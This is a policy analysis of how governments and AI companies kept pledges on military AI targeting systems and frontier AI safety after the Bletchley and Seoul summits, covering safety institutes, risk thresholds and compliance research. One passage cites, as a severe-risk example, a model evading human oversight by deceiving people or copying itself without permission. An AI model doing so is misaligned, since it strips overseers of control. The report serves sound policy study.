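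The rulebook will matter most for programmes that aim to speed up decisions. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised £1 billion for a Digital Targeting Web, due in 2027, which will connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. A month earlier the army had tested Asgard, an early part of this approach, on a NATO exercise in Estonia. Software helped soldiers find targets and match them to weapons, and the army reported that this cut the process from hours to minutes. In September 2025 the ministry announced a planning and targeting partnership with Palantir, the maker of Maven.

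A few minutes may be ample for an officer to judge one tank in an open field, but they are not enough to judge 50 possible targets in a town. An outsider would need to know how many targets each officer receives at the busiest hour, which the ministry's public claims about speed do not include. Britain tested Asgard on an exercise, where nobody was trying to kill the staff or destroy their communications, so even good results would be weak evidence of how review would work in war. There is no public evidence that British officers have approved targets without examining them, so there is no demonstrated gap between the formula and their conduct.

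Britain's diplomacy has been weaker than its ministers' language. Prime Minister Keir Starmer warned the General Assembly in September 2024 that AI was "being deployed for military use without agreed rules" and promised that Britain would lead again. A month later a defence minister said Britain was working "constructively and proactively" on the expert group's elements. In May 2025 it helped lead a joint statement that called the CCW the best chance of progress. But Britain was not among the 42 states that announced in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate in the CCW, although France, Germany and 12 other NATO members were.

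*UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by Article 36, a group that campaigns for a treaty, argues that Britain organises statements to keep the subject out of New York but stays silent when it could help the talks in Geneva. The criticism of Britain's leadership is fair. However, Starmer did not promise a treaty or a date for negotiations, and a government can support the CCW while thinking a draft is not ready. Britain's absence shows that its effort falls short of its ambition, but it does not show that Britain has broken its pledges about its own weapons.

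### South Korea: the sentry and the summit

The Blueprint is the right standard for judging South Korea's sentry guns, because the pledges from the AI summit the country hosted in May 2024 leave out weapons, and its own AI law exempts systems used only for defence.

The best-known South Korean weapon of this kind is the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin developed in the 2000s for the border with North Korea. It has a machine gun, cameras that detect and follow people, and a loudspeaker for challenging intruders. Accounts differ on whether it can fire without human approval. In 2010, when the army was testing the gun at the border, a company spokesman said that it could watch automatically but could not fire automatically, which would leave the decision to shoot with an operator in a command post.

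Another South Korean company, DoDAAM, built a larger gun turret, the Super aEgis II, mainly for export. Its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself, but that all their customers had asked for safeguards. The company then required the operator to enter a password and give the order to shoot. Because the original could fire alone, outsiders would have to inspect the turret's software to be sure that a person still controls it.

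Operators at the border also have an unusually long time to act. According to the BBC, the turret could lock on to a person 2.2 kilometres away in the dark. Someone walking towards it at five kilometres an hour would need 26 minutes to reach it. In that time, operators could look at the picture, warn the person and consult an officer. The usual argument for automatic fire is that operators lack time, but this hardly applies to a lone walker. It would apply more strongly in a mass attack, when one operator might have to watch many guns.

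South Korea is likely to face that problem elsewhere as its population ages. Its armed forces shrank to about 450,000 people in 2025, and under a 2023 defence plan, uncrewed systems would move from remote control to partial and then full autonomy. The military created a drone command in 2023, and in 2025 the defence ministry announced plans to train 500,000 soldiers to operate drones. This suggests that the ministry still expects people to pilot many of its drones.

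The plan for autonomy does not violate the Blueprint, which requires appropriate human involvement but bans no weapon. The available evidence also does not show that a South Korean sentry gun or drone has attacked a person without an operator's order. But South Korea's forces have had little occasion to use these weapons in combat, so their conduct has never been tested the way other armies' conduct has been in Gaza and Ukraine.

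### How practice changes the standard

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, and her colleagues study how weapons in use change how much human control governments consider enough. In a 2018 article, Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued that standards for the use of force develop through what armed forces build, train for and do, as well as through treaties and debates. A practice can become normal because many people repeat it, even if nobody openly defends it.

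Bode and Tom Watts applied this idea to air defence in their 2021 report *Meaning-less Human Control*. They examined 28 systems and several accidents, including attacks on friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. Militaries had automated more of the work over decades because missiles and aircraft became faster. Operators still had the authority to intervene, but they often lacked the time, information or understanding of the system to question its output. They concluded that this reduced role had become an accepted form of human control. Diplomats in Geneva rarely examined it, since many governments treated air defence as an old and uncontroversial use of autonomy.

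The same process could spread to the systems described here. If officers clear targets in 20 seconds during one war, the next army can design its software and staffing around that speed. Its lawyers may then call such a review normal, and "appropriate" or "context-appropriate" involvement will come to mean less under the same wording. Pledges with vague standards are the most exposed, because their meaning depends on what armed forces usually do.

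However, practice can also raise the standard of human control. British commanders in Afghanistan wanted a person to choose Brimstone's targets, and DoDAAM's customers asked for a lock on a gun that could fire on its own. In both cases, users feared what an unsupervised weapon might do and had enough time to involve a person. Pressure to lower the standard is greatest where attacks are fast, links fail or commanders demand large numbers of targets. The evidence from air defence is stronger than that from Gaza, because investigators published findings on several of the accidents, while the Israeli army disputes accounts of how its officers reviewed targets.

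The table applies each government's formula to one or two of its systems. "None shown" means public evidence reveals no gap, which does not prove that the state keeps its word.

| State and system | Formula | Human's task | Time available | Grade of evidence | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, Lavender | "Independent examinations" of targets | Reportedly, confirm that the target is male and approve the strike | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | Scoring tool: several independent sources. Review time: alleged and disputed | If the reports are true, contradiction of the army's directive, and formal compliance with the claim that a person approves each strike |
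| Israel, the Gospel | The same | Look over a recommended building and approve the strike | Reportedly short, with no firm figure | System and pace: officially confirmed. Brief review: alleged and disputed | If the reports are true, the same as for Lavender |
| Ukraine, terminal guidance | Humans remain responsible | Choose and mark the target | Until the link fails; the last 500 metres take about 18 seconds | Use of the technology: several independent sources. Drones choosing targets: alleged and disputed | None shown |
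| Britain, Asgard | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Judge targets that software helps to find | Minutes for the whole process | Exercise: officially confirmed. Quality of review: unknown | None shown |
| South Korea, sentry guns | Responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" | Identify the intruder and decide whether to fire | Up to about 26 minutes for a person on foot | Guns: several independent sources. Automatic firing mode: alleged and disputed | None shown |

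## What governments did after the Bletchley and Seoul summits

American officers who used Maven in the war on Iran relied partly on Claude, a commercial model that civilians also use. Governments made their main promises about such general-purpose models at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Several of these promises are specific enough for an outsider to check, and governments have kept some of them.

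### Specific and vague promises

The Bletchley promises are in the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the leaders' declaration from Seoul, its annex, and a longer statement by ministers.

| Text | Who agreed | Promises an outsider can check | Vague promises |
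|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and the EU | Meet again in 2024; support an international network of research on frontier AI safety | Cooperate more; build national policies, which may differ |
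| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU | Support new or larger AI safety institutes; develop an international network | Promote a common scientific understanding; make testing methods more compatible |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | The Bletchley signatories except Brazil, China and Ireland, plus Mexico and New Zealand | Work on thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before the next summit; support further scientific reports | Set up frameworks for managing risk; promote outside testing of models |

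New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024. China took part in the Seoul discussions but did not sign the ministers' statement. Russia agreed to none of these texts.

Some of the promises were so vague that almost nothing a government did could contradict them. At Bletchley the countries resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI, and they recognised that their approaches might differ. A government can claim to have done that whether it has a strict law or no law at all.

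The ministers' promise on thresholds was different because it included a task and a date. A threshold here means a level of capability at which a model would pose a severe risk without added safeguards. Their two examples were a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds with companies and researchers, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

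The British government described the agreement in stronger terms than the ministers had signed. It announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers had agreed only to try to have proposals ready.

### Armed forces and the defence exemptions

The Bletchley Declaration lists housing, employment, transport, education, health, accessibility and justice as areas where AI is already in use, and expresses special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It does not mention armies, weapons or intelligence agencies. The Seoul ministers discussed weapons, but only chemical and biological ones in the hands of non-state actors.

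The ministers also limited their promise of national frameworks to "commercially or publicly available" frontier AI, so it doesn't cover a model that a defence ministry builds for itself. It is less clear whether the promise covers a commercial model that an army buys. The text covers the "use" of such models without excluding any user, but no signatory appears to have read it as a promise about military operations. Leaving military use unmentioned probably made it easier for China, Israel, Ukraine and the United States to agree to the same text.

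Legislators later wrote the same boundary into law. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. South Korea's AI law likewise exempts systems used only for national defence or security. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a binding treaty that Britain, the United States and the EU have signed, also excludes matters of national defence.

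The word "exclusively" limits the European exemption. A company that sells one general-purpose model to both hospitals and an army must still meet the AI Act's duties for that model. These duties concern how the company tests and documents the model, not how an officer uses it to choose a target. A targeting program that only armies use is fully exempt.

European legislators had a legal reason for the exemption, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. They also argued in the act's preamble that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The lack of specific international rules on the subject weakens this argument, and the CCW's parties have not even agreed to negotiate a treaty. A government can therefore refer questions about military AI to the CCW talks in Geneva when it legislates at home, and then oppose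 new rules there.

No signatory broke its word here, because the pledges excluded military AI. That field has grown since the summits, though. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped their bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026.

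### The thresholds at Paris and New Delhi

France held the next summit in Paris in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) had already noted that the French government gave innovation a higher priority. About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, in which they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments from them. They proposed no thresholds and set no new date for any.

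The United States and Britain did not endorse the statement. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The British government objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Britain's criticism of the French text was reasonable, since it had co-chaired the meeting that produced the promise on thresholds, but it did not bring an agreed proposal of its own to Paris.

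India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. The declaration relies on voluntary initiatives, many of them meant to spread access to AI, and does not resume the work on thresholds. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government totally rejected "global governance of AI".

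The failure is less serious because the ministers expressed only an "ambition" and never guaranteed a result, but it is still the clearest lapse in the record of these summits.

Other bodies have done parts of the work. Companies wrote thresholds for their own models, and in July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Legislators also set thresholds, but mostly for the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, and South Korea and California use 10<sup>26</sup> to help decide which models their safety rules cover. These computation thresholds help determine whether a company has duties, but they don't define when a model is too dangerous to release, which is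 what the ministers had set out to do.

The scientific work went better. The ministers had looked forward to a final report on the safety of advanced AI before the Paris summit, and the project's leader, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published it in January 2025. The countries had also resolved to support later reports. A *Second Key Update* (2025) followed in November, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) came out in February. These reports endorse no particular policy, which probably helped governments keep supporting them despite disagreeing about regulation.

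### Safety institutes and their powers

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan founded one in February 2024. By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues had counted seven jurisdictions with such a body, including Canada, France, Singapore and the EU. Britain had set aside about £100 million for its institute until 2030, while the American institute had $10 million for 2024 and 2025 and around a dozen staff.

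The institutes test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also develop testing methods and advise on standards. The British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers, according to Araujo and colleagues, so they could not compel a company to hand over a model. The EU's AI Office is an exception, because it also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

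At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British institute the access they had agreed to, according to Politico reporting cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The companies were at fault, but the governments had chosen an arrangement that depended on the companies' consent.

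In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They agreed on a common basis for assessing the risks of advanced AI and reported on a first joint test of a model. The meeting took place within six months of the Seoul summit, where leaders had stated their "shared ambition" to develop such a network.

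In 2025 the British and American institutes and the international network all dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December.

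The new names reflect a change in priorities, but governments did not break the Seoul promise by adopting them. The leaders had supported "AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions", a phrase broad enough to cover all the renamed bodies.

### Britain's promised law

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised legislation to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, but gave no date. A year later, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) found that it had still not acted on the promise.

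*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by the autumn of 2026 British ministers still disagreed on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. On 12 October the government announced new measures against AI risks (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). That month it also proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This would address the weakness that the British institute has had since 2023, though enforcing an inspection in California would be difficult without American help.

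On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that British law still lacks, among other things, powers to access models, require incident reports and stop a dangerous system. It also noted that nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.

On 7 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British AI law, telling the BBC that it was "not something any one country could pass" and might cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). His remarks followed a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service.

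The fear of losing access has some basis. When Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected partners in 2026, European institutions remained largely without access, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). A company could also withhold a product more easily from Britain than from the EU, because Britain's market is smaller. But the claim that no single country could pass such a law is too strong. South Korea, whose economy is smaller than Britain's, has passed an AI law, and California has passed one on frontier models.

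Unless the government changes course again, this reverses its promise at home. The Seoul statement is too vague to establish that the government breached it, because ministers only recognised their "role to establish frameworks" for frontier AI and did not say that the frameworks had to be laws.

### The United States: from a revoked order to early access

Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. It had been the main federal framework for frontier AI, and at first nothing comparable replaced it, although the United States had not promised other countries that it would keep this particular order.

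Some US states passed their own laws. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that a December 2025 presidential order against state AI laws generally cannot override them without an act of Congress.

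Federal policy changed again after Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. In May 2026 the White House was considering an order to vet new models before release. The June order set up a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

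On 12 June the Commerce Department went beyond voluntary measures and used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. One of them, Fable 5, was a version with added safeguards that the company had released to the public days earlier. Both models returned on 1 July. The Future of Life Institute notes that the department cited national security. OpenAI later limited the release of a new model at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis describes the outcome as a licensing system in practice.

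The administration had revoked its predecessor's reporting rules, yet it intervened more forcefully than its predecessor ever had. Its intervention came closer to the concerns of Bletchley and Seoul, where governments had worried about cyberattacks and wanted tests before release, but it lacked the publicly agreed criteria that the thresholds were supposed to supply. Export controls are also poorly suited to the purpose, because their legal aim is to keep technology from foreigners, not to establish whether a model is safe.

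The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration refused to release information about its testing framework. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of what a model can do might help attackers. But outsiders cannot tell which models officials examined, what they tested or why two models became acceptable after 19 days. The 2025 revocation counts as a reversal, and the 2026 measures undo part of it, but in a way that nobody outside the government can check.

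### The EU, South Korea and China

The EU has gone furthest in making rules for frontier models. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show that they comply by following a code of practice. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes the code's safety chapter as covering a model's whole life.

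Under the code, each developer must define tiers of systemic risk based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. The developer must also estimate when its models might pass the highest tier they have reached. It has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues see such rules as evidence of growing international agreement on how to prepare for AI emergencies. However, developers choose their own tiers, so the code does not provide common thresholds.

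Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the law and show their compliance another way.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI inside products such as machinery, the proposed date was August 2028. The proposal did not delay the duties for frontier models.

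South Korea's parliament passed its AI law in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models above a computation threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and set up a system for responding to incidents. Companies have little financial reason to comply, because the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000) and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

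China's main rules are older than the Bletchley Declaration. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to register models that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues explain that the assessments cover "core socialist values", discrimination and reliability, among other things. A national standard of April 2025 added detailed tests for 31 kinds of risk. These rules require Chinese companies to do more before release than most American companies had to do in 2025, but they mainly address content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophic risks.

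Newer Chinese documents mention catastrophic risks from AI. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. A non-binding official safety framework, updated in September 2025, warns that AI could escape human control or help people with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In October 2025 China added AI risk monitoring and assessment to its Cybersecurity Law. China has built "risk-based policies", as it agreed to do at Bletchley, though with different risks in mind from those that dominated the summit.

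The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and China's rules were in force before the Bletchley summit, so the summits did not prompt all these rules. South Korea's law is more likely to have resulted from the summits because it followed them so soon, but the country's parliament had also been discussing AI bills for years.

### What the companies promised

On the first day of the Seoul summit, Britain and South Korea announced promises from 16 AI companies, which the UK government said the two countries had "secured". The leaders only took "note" of these promises in their declaration.

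The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to do the following:

- publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, in a form that lets others assess whether a model has crossed them
- in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below the thresholds

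More companies later joined the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), for a total of 20. Britain last updated its page on the commitments on 7 February 2025, to add new names. The most useful record of which companies kept their commitments comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices. Zhang and colleagues count both as failures, bringing the total to eight of the 20 companies.

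That count dates from December 2025 and is the latest to cover all the signatories. The Future of Life Institute examined seven of them, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, and found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework. The EU's code requires Mistral to give the AI Office a framework, so regulators may have a document that the public has not seen.

A published framework may still commit a company to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practice of all its competitors would have scored 54 per cent.

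The criteria demand more than the Seoul commitments do, so these low scores do not prove that the companies broke their promises. However, every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. An outsider cannot assess whether a model has crossed such a threshold, although the companies agreed in the Seoul commitments that this should be possible.

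The promise to hold back dangerous models has also weakened. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Readers can check Anthropic's change themselves by comparing the old and new versions of its policy.

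Under the Seoul text, companies' approaches "may evolve" if the companies publicly explain why. Anthropic did give its reasons, so the commitments arguably permit its reversal, which suggests they were not very firm.

Some legislators have since made parts of these voluntary promises legally binding. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law gives companies an incentive to promise less, because doing so can reduce their risk of a fine.

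### Promises and outcomes

The table includes the companies' promises because governments announced and encouraged them, but a company's failure is not in itself a state's broken pledge.

| Promise | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet again after Bletchley | 2024 | Kept in Seoul in May 2024 | None |
| Support scientific reports on AI risk | First full report before Paris, February 2025 | Kept in January 2025, with a further report in 2026 | None |
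| Support safety institutes and build a network | None | Kept; several bodies and the network later changed their names | None |
| Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk | Before Paris, February 2025 | No joint proposal at Paris or New Delhi | Lapse |
| Establish national frameworks for frontier AI | None | EU and South Korean laws in force; the United States revoked its 2023 order and began early testing in 2026 | United States: reversal, partly undone |
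| Britain's own promise of a law on the most powerful models | None | The business secretary rejected an AI law in December 2026 | Reversal |
| Make AI safe "for the good of all" | None | The summit texts omit military use, and the EU and South Korea exempt it | Excluded field |
| Companies: give governments access before release | None | Three of four had not done so by April 2024 | Companies' delay |
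| Companies: publish safety frameworks | Before Paris, February 2025 | 12 of 20 had done so by December 2025 | Companies' lapse |
| Companies: hold back models with intolerable risks | None | Four leading developers weakened or dropped their pause pledges | Companies' reversal |

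## What a gap does and does not show about a pledge's credibility

Researchers also score how well governments keep the promises they make at summits of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies and the European Union. Most scores are high, which means that governments did roughly what they had promised. But a high score does not by itself show that a pledge was credible. A pledge is credible if other states can rely on it even when keeping it becomes inconvenient, and they gain little from a promise to do what a government had planned anyway.

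### Scores for governments and companies

The G7 Research Group's *G7/8 Compliance Studies* go back to the Lyon summit of 1996. The group, a network of scholars, students and professionals based at the University of Toronto, selects some of the promises from each summit. About a year later it gives each member one of three scores:

- +1 for full compliance
- 0 for partial compliance or work in progress
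- −1 for failing to comply or acting against the promise

Analysts average the scores of the seven countries and the EU. They convert the average, *s*, into a percentage with the formula 100 × (*s* + 1) ÷ 2, so a score of 0 becomes 50 per cent. A promise that every member partly kept therefore gets the same 50 per cent as one that half the members kept and half broke.

At the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, G7 leaders promised to steer AI towards inclusion and "equal opportunities" at work. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gave France 0 and the other seven members +1. The average is +0.88 (7 ÷ 8), which the formula converts to 94 per cent.

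To earn +1, a member had to take at least four "strong actions", such as funding research on AI and jobs or setting up retraining programmes. The evidence for Canada includes a fund to help smaller firms pay for computing power, an investment in an Ericsson telecommunications project and grants to six technology companies around Ottawa, partly for drones that monitor avalanches. These may be sensible policies, but the analysts did not have to show that work became more equal, or that Canada would not have spent the money without the promise. A single yearly score can also hide a change in policy. The United States received +1 for a period in which President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI.

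The table gives the final scores for the AI and digital promises made at the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. The scores come from the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026).

| Promise | Average | Percentage | Members with a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support AI adoption by small and medium-sized firms | +0.75 | 88% | Japan, United States |
| Adopt AI for energy systems and supply chains | +0.75 | 88% | Britain, Japan |
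| Work with developing countries to close digital divides | +0.88 | 94% | Germany |
| Promote investment in quantum technology | +1.00 | 100% | None |
| Promote protection of data against quantum computers | +0.75 | 88% | France, Japan |
| Train people for jobs in quantum technology | +0.75 | 88% | Italy, United States |

The average across all subjects was 80 per cent, down from 92 per cent for the previous summit, but the group scored only 20 of the leaders' 148 promises. The lowest score, 31 per cent, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with criteria for a minimum standard. Members can "promote" investment in many ways, but they can keep this promise only by producing a roadmap. The AI promises in the sample also commit governments to spreading the technology, which most of them already wanted to do, and none requires a government to hold back a weapon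 or a dangerous model.

AI companies scored much lower on the promises they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, and scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. On securing model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

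A zero means that a company did not publish enough evidence. The company may still guard its model weights well but not describe how, because the details could help thieves. High scores also need careful interpretation. The companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them had no models that generate either and passed automatically. All 16 earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

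The two sets of scores do not show that governments keep their word better than companies, because the Toronto analysts give credit for a few helpful actions, whereas Wang and colleagues required public evidence on each point. The two scorers in the Wang study initially disagreed on about one judgment in four, largely because the commitments were vague.

### Promises that require little change

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) explains why a high rate of compliance with treaties may mean little. It answers scholars who had found that states generally obey treaties and had concluded that punishment is hardly necessary. The paper compares their reasoning to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Orchestras in a district that has cut rehearsals play no more of them than orchestras elsewhere, so the board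 member decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

The paper therefore measures a treaty's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe that alternative directly, so the paper suggests estimating it from the situation when the states signed or from the trend in the years before.

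By this measure, many Cold War arms agreements were shallow. The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed both sides to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent, as they already planned to do. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its parties violated it more often. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced.

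Downs and colleagues also use a model of a tariff treaty to show why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. As the agreed cuts become larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions. Downs and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as the START treaty, which cut nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent without enforcement provisions. They doubt that it was as deep as it looks, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and would probably not have continued its earlier build-up.

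Their argument concerns treaties, but it applies at least as strongly to non-binding pledges, because breaking one carries even less risk of punishment. The American Political Declaration mostly repeated existing Pentagon policy, and China's proposed ban would not require it to give up any known weapon. Britain and the United States had announced their AI safety institutes half a year before they promised in Seoul to support such bodies. Agreeing on thresholds for severe risk would have required more, because a common threshold might one day have obliged a government to stop one of its own companies. The governments never produced one. These cases fit the theory but are too few to prove it.

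### Signing as a sign of what a state already does

Even when states that sign an agreement behave better than those that do not, the agreement may not be the reason. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) examined Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Governments that accept it promise not to restrict the foreign payments needed for ordinary trade. The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per country per year. Governments that had signed restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 observations (26 per cent), compared with 1,326 of 1,746 (76 per cent) for those that had not.

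The difference is weaker evidence of the treaty's success than it appears, because the share of countries with restrictions had already fallen from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before they signed. In those last years before signing, they behaved much like countries that had already signed. The Fund encouraged governments to sign once they had lifted their restrictions.

Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. If the people who take it already differ from those who don't, their later health does not show what the drug did. Some relevant differences between states, such as how strongly a government believes in open markets, cannot be measured. After correcting statistically for such factors, von Stein found that the legal commitment had little effect of its own and mainly separated states already inclined to comply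 from the rest.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that this selection is a problem but dispute the conclusion. They argue that a treaty can both screen and constrain states, and that von Stein's correction relies on strong statistical assumptions. The timing does not settle the matter either, because a government may lift its restrictions in order to sign, in which case the treaty influenced its conduct before it became a party.

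The same uncertainty applies to the White House commitments. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Likewise, if the 35 states that signed the REAIM principles in 2026 turn out to supervise military AI more carefully than others, that may be because careful states were more willing to sign.

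### How much a signature tells other states

A pledge that changes nothing at home can still be useful abroad if it shows which governments are serious. It can only show this if governments that intend to ignore the pledge have some reason not to make it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by paying in advance, for example by mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning.

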